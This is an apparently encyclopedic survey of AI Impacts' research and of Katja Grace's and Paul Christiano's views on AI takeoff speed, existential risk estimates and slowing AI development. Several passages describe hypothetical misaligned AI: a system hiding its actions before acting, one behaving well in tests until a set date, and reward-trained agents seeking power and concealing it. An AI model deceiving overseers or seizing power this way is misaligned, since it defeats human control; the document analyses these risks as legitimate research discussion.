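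In *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), Grace guessed that the jump from conventional explosives to nuclear weapons was so large because nuclear reactions release about a hundred thousand times as much energy as chemical ones for the same mass. A physicist could have looked that up before 1945. But nobody has comparable figures for intelligence, so forecasters who reject historical trends have little to replace them with. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, AI Impacts also warns against concluding from a loose analogy with the bomb that AI will advance just as abruptly.

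AI might still differ from ships and explosives in two ways. First, AI could help to improve AI, which would make each step faster than the last. AI Impacts answers that such feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world, though it says a quantitative model that predicted very fast growth could change its mind. Second, a developer can copy a finished AI system onto many computers at once. AI Impacts points out that this is true of all software. A new audio player also spreads quickly, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse.

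The reply about copying works only if a slightly worse AI is already in wide use, so it depends on gradual progress, which is the point in dispute. The reply about feedback is a reasonable starting point, but most feedback loops don't improve the thing that does the research. There is little direct evidence from AI. Neither the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 nor AlexNet, a famous image-recognition system, showed a jump of more than ten years' progress, and the team had only two years of data from before AlexNet.

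### Christiano's case for continuous progress

Christiano made a more general argument for gradual change in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the world almost as much, so the change would begin before the most powerful systems existed.

His test for a "slow" takeoff is also specific: world output should double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so even a "slow" takeoff would be extremely fast and might leave society only a few years to adjust.

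Human evolution looks like a counterexample, because people achieve far more than chimpanzees with fairly similar brains. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or build machines. He says that qualities nobody is trying to improve often change abruptly, whereas AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, went through the essay passage by passage in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. He accepts that a slightly worse AI will probably come first but denies that it must have nearly as much impact. He points out that no cryptocurrency with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth as many transactions a year earlier. He suggests that an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing might wait, while one that could hide everything might act. He also thinks evolution shows that a small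 design change can open up many new abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

The historical data support part of Christiano's case. Jumps were concentrated in secondary features and rare in main performance, as one would expect from his answer about evolution. However, only six trends tracked a product's main performance, and the data do not show how improvements in technology lead to economic change, the point on which Yudkowsky disagrees with him.

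Kokotajlo came closer to that question when, for AI Impacts, he checked the doubling test against estimates of past world output. Under a scaled-up version of the test, output should double over 1,200 years before it doubles in 300. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years just before. This did not technically violate the test, because output had doubled in the 1,200 years up to 1200. Estimates for such distant periods are a weak guide to AI, and Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic growth is the wrong thing to measure.

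### A seven-month jump

In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. That is roughly 6% of the ten-year lead that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity.

The jump was not trivial. Ten years is a sensible threshold for bridges, whose record goes back centuries, but the record for AI hacking is only a few years long, and a few months of progress in it can change a great deal. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Anthropic thought the model dangerous enough to start a program worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Losing seven months' warning matters more to the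 people defending that software than how the jump compares with the Great Eastern.

### Technologies people held back from

AI Impacts has also looked for cases where people had strong reasons to pursue a technology but held back, which is relevant to Grace's case for slowing AI. Heninger studied three: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate) and trials that infect volunteers to test a vaccine. In a 2023 summary of this work, Korzekwa estimated the value at stake at hundreds of billions of dollars or more. He concluded that social norms can hold a technology back, especially when regulation reinforces them.

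The argument is weakest where it claims that anyone was strongly tempted. Korzekwa acknowledged that it was unclear who could have captured all that value. A cooler climate would benefit almost everyone, but no company could charge for it. AI companies sell their product directly, so they have more to lose by holding back.

Stewart's 2023 piece is about scientists who considered whether their own research could end the world. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, for example, calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The cases show that researchers sometimes take such a danger seriously enough to investigate it before going ahead. They are a weaker guide to AI, because the physicists could check their fear with well-understood equations and AI researchers have nothing similar. A collection of such cases also leaves out any scientists who never considered whether their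 research was dangerous.

In 2024 Heninger studied how a cause becomes partisan, which could happen to AI safety. Heninger found that environmentalism divides the parties in the United States more than most other issues do, more than it does in other countries, and more than it did in the past, and concluded that the split was not inevitable. The polls support these comparisons well, but they can't show which decisions caused the split or whether different ones would have prevented it. That makes it hard to draw practical advice for AI safety from the history of one movement in one country.

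## What its founders and staff have said about AI risk

Grace thinks AI could end humanity's control over its future, but she has also published one of the longest lists of reasons why it might not.

### The argument and its gaps

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) first set out the argument as she had heard it in years of conversations with people who work on AI risk:

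1. If people build AI more capable than the most capable human, any given system will probably be goal-directed, meaning that it tries to bring about particular outcomes. Such systems are useful, because the owner can name a result and leave the rest to the machine.
2. The outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to give a machine a chosen goal reliably, and most goals are easier to reach with resources and control that people also need.
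3. Systems with bad goals will get their way, either quickly, by improving themselves, or slowly, by gathering money and power.

She objects to the first step because "goal-directed" covers too wide a range of machines. The dangerous kind is a maximizer, which always takes whatever action scores best on a single measure and so has a reason to control everything that could affect the score. She imagines a range of thermostats, from an ordinary one that switches the heating on to one that builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. Buyers want machines that get things done, but if maximizers tend to wreck whatever their owners forgot to mention, buyers will prefer something milder, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules.

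On the second step, Grace disputes Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. He argued that if a designer left just one thing, such as boredom, out of a machine's values, its ideal future might be the same perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that people make this mistake when they write down human values from memory, like a child who draws a face and forgets the nose, whereas AI trained on many examples draws convincing faces. She adds that people's values differ too, so a future run by a machine whose values were slightly off might be no worse than one run by another person.

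The face comparison answers the fear that AI will misunderstand what people want much better than it answers the fear that AI will understand and not care. In his 2021 interview with Grace, Filan pointed out that a developer can only select systems that behave well in tests, and that systems with many different goals would pass, such as the goal of playing nice until it was definitely 2023 and then going wild. Grace agreed that this looked like a real problem.

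She argues at greater length against the third step. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the world because of knowledge that other people built up and shared. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive at the time. She concludes that an AI somewhat smarter than a person should not be expected to invent more than a society. It may also lack wages, property, legal rights and anyone's trust.

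This argument is strongest when applied to a single machine. Grace accepted that a large group of AI systems could do far more, and guessed they would be better than people at absorbing information and working together. Filan replied that the gap between AI and people might resemble the one between people and dogs, which are not hard to trick. Grace granted that intelligence alone might be enough at some level, but complained that nobody has worked out what that level is or how long machines would take to reach it.

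Grace also applies the same argument to corporations. They can do things no individual can, they pursue profit, and their goals do not quite match anyone's. By the same reasoning they should have destroyed humanity, but people mostly keep them under control. Someone could answer that corporations are made of people, or are not clever enough. Grace says the argument then needs to include that difference, which the usual version does not.

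Grace concluded that AI was "a reasonable concern" but could not see how anyone would come to think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answered her point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They argued that existing work had dealt with her objections, or that the objections disappeared if the argument for AI risk was stated slightly differently. They also argued that current methods of aligning AI would probably not prevent a catastrophe.

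In a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace said that none of the counterarguments on her list was decisive and that each only made a bad outcome somewhat less likely. She also said that the pandemic had lowered her opinion of how people respond to danger. Before it, she would have expected everyone to be wearing good masks by the second day.

### What her numbers add up to

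In the slides for a talk, *Will AI end everything?*, Grace reframed the argument as a question of how much thinking, by people and machines together, will go towards bad futures and how much towards good ones. An interviewer later asked her to estimate the probability of each step in a similar argument. She gave a 70% chance that agentic AI, meaning AI that pursues goals by itself, would control most AI tools, a 90% chance that it would then achieve its goals, and a 50% chance that those goals would be bad.

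0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.315, or about 32%.

Her estimate of catastrophe was lower than 32%, because the interview had a step before these and another after them. The 70% applied only if, by 2040, AI tools could run a civil service department with a hundredth of the staff. She gave that a 50% chance, which halves the result to about 16%. She then gave a 25% chance that policy would delay such AI by ten years, and thought a delay of that length would remove 30% of the badness. Together these reduce the result by a further 7.5%, to 14.6%, which was rounded to 15% in the interview.

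(The interview's published list of outcomes adds up to 112%. It gives a 12% chance that policy saves the day, but her answers imply 1.2%, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point.)

Multiplying the figures like this is sound only if each one is estimated on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened. The calculation also treats goals as either good or bad and covers only one route to disaster, so it leaves out cases such as a dictator using obedient AI to enslave everyone. The 15% is not strictly a forecast for 2040, because Grace was thinking partly of AI that gains power gradually over the long run.

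The inputs to Grace's calculation are less reliable than its arithmetic. She first put the chance of bad goals at 25%, then doubled it because the final answer seemed too low. The result therefore partly reflects what she already believed, and with her first figure it would have been about 7%. Her 90% estimate is also higher than her explanation supports. She described a chance of between 0.1% and 10% that AI would take over very fast and, failing that, perhaps an 80% chance that it would eventually end up with all the power, which comes to between 80% and 82%.

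Her other figures vary too. In the 2023 podcast, she said that her last rough calculation had given about a 19% chance of the world being destroyed, and that her estimate might have risen since. In December 2022, she had written that about half of surveyed researchers were more pessimistic than she was, which would put her own estimate near the median of 5% to 10% that she reported. These guesses suggest that she thinks the risk is serious but well below 50%.

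### The case for slowing down

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained of a double standard. She wrote that people who feared AI would kill everyone had spent some fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but when that proved hard, they dismissed the idea of persuading others to slow down as unrealistic. She leaned towards trying to slow AI but could have gone either way, and mainly wanted people to think about it.

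Some thought slowing AI down was futile because people always end up building valuable technologies. Grace listed many that people had held back, including human cloning, nuclear energy and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Such cases show that societies can slow technologies down, but not that they choose the right ones to slow. When the podcast's hosts asked for a dangerous technology that people had successfully slowed, she named the 1970s pause in some genetic engineering experiments, but said she did not know how dangerous the work had been.

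Even a short delay seemed valuable to her because each extra year gives eight billion people more time to improve the situation, and politics and public opinion can change quickly.

The more serious objection is that if careful developers slow down, reckless ones will win. Grace replied with a simple game. Two sides each decide whether to build powerful AI, which costs one unit. If only one side builds and everyone survives, the builder takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both sides lose ten units in a catastrophe. These are the average results for one side:

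| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each side's best move is to copy its rival, so if both hold back, neither has a reason to start. This differs from the usual arms race, in which building is always the better choice.

With Grace's payoffs, building alone is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, a threshold well above any of her own estimates. She stressed that she had made the payoffs up, and extinction is surely worse than losing a race. If extinction means losing a hundred units instead of ten, the threshold drops to about 8%. But if the rival is certain to build, building remains the better choice until the risk reaches 90%, no matter how bad extinction is, because in this game a second builder doesn't add to the danger.

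A rival who will not stop is therefore the hardest case for Grace. She modeled this case in more detail, assuming that the rival puts everything into speed and that each side's safety work helps the other half as much as it helps itself. In her example, the best choice was still to spend everything on safety, which gives up any chance of winning but gets the rival halfway to a safe system. As a friend in her essay objected, this works only if the rival uses the research. Grace said the answer was sensitive to many plausible assumptions, and claimed only that racing was not obviously right.

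Another reply is that if companies pause releases while computer chips keep improving, the next model could be a bigger jump, and people would have had less practice with intermediate models. Grace told Hear This Idea that this could be worse, but she thought a short pause would make a longer one more likely. She had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. She also suggested that the United States might slow down a lot by itself. China would see that America was giving up an advantage and might conclude that its fear of AI was real.

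Grace thanked Korzekwa, Stein-Perlman, Stewart and Heninger, among many others, for discussion or encouragement, but this doesn't show whether they agreed with her. Korzekwa's 2023 work on restraint supports her answer on futility, but it and Stewart's piece from the same year are about how people respond to dangerous technology, not how dangerous AI is. Stein-Perlman's work on surveys and polls covers other people's views.

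### A firmer view by 2026

In May 2024, the AI Impacts blog listed a new essay by Grace, "The first future and the best future". In its subtitle, she writes that slowing AI seems "worth trying" in order to avoid extinction and still reach utopia. This is firmer than her tentative yes in 2022, and it makes clear that she wants delay for the sake of a better future with advanced technology.

That August she and Nathan Young published AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, with counterarguments and a poll on which were most convincing. The list opens with capable AI agents whose goals conflict with human welfare, much the same argument she had criticized two years before. *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, the AI Impacts wiki page behind the post, warns that the arguments often concern the same scenarios, which means they are not ten separate pieces of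 evidence.

One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* was worried about AI but thought none of the ten arguments did a very good job of explaining why. An AI researcher replied in *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)* that the danger was real but far enough away for work on both capabilities and safety to continue.

Grace and Young also tried the arguments on the American public, in a study that Grace (2024) called "a casual little survey" in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. A study like this can help a writer choose which argument to lead with, but it can't show which one is right, since a bad argument may still persuade people.

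By May 2026 Grace was recommending a popular version of her own case, a podcast by the NPR journalist Ben Bradford. In *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, Grace (2026) said she was thrilled with it. She had long wanted more short accounts of why AI poses an existential risk, but had kept putting off writing one. This is a change of emphasis from 2022, but not a reversal, because she had meant her list of gaps to contribute to pages setting out both sides.

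### Christiano's warning

In April 2023, Christiano estimated a 22% chance that AI would eventually take over, and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

Christiano became much more specific about timing when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He put it at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said these figures expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model. They imply that he expects the annual risk to rise, from 4% in the first year to an average of about 6% a year over the following two. It is unclear whether his overall estimate has gone up since 2023, because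 his earlier figures had no calendar dates.

He gave two main reasons. The first was that AI might be able to do all the work of AI research within several months to several years, after which each improvement would produce more and better AI researchers. He thought this could bring more progress in algorithms in six months than the field had made in nearly a decade, and he believed the result would be superintelligent AI. The second was that companies use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He said recent incidents showed that this risk was more than theoretical.

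Both of Christiano's reasons conflict with Grace's 2022 list. She knew of no strong reason to expect very fast growth in AI abilities at around human level, and she pointed out that feedback loops can be slow. Christiano thinks the feedback loop he describes may be fast, though he calls the evidence very uncertain. Grace also described a possible future in which most customers wanted tools that simply turned one thing into another, and agents stayed rare. The training Christiano describes makes that future look less likely. Agents trained this way still might not be maximizers, because a system trained with rewards does not necessarily want reward.

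They also picture the danger differently. In her interview estimates, Grace attributed most of the risk to a gradual handover, in which AI might break no laws and simply make better decisions. Christiano warns of a sudden acceleration within a few years. But their advice overlaps, since he wants developers to slow down where necessary and governments to coordinate within and between countries.

Christiano's new post also revives a disagreement about whether people concerned about AI risk should join AI companies. Many have done so in the hope of influencing them from inside. Grace was "particularly skeptical" of this in 2022. She argued that if the machines will have bad values whoever builds them, it hardly matters how thoughtful the people who turn them on are. She admitted that she would still give a lot to be in the room. One of Christiano's harsher critics, who had also been affiliated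 with OpenAI, commented on his statement that the connection had led safety researchers, including both of them, to behave with low integrity.

Christiano is better placed than an ordinary employee to answer Grace's objection, because he sits on a safety committee with formal authority to halt a model's release. But another commenter pointed out that most of the extinction risk comes from training a model and running it inside the company, before it is released.
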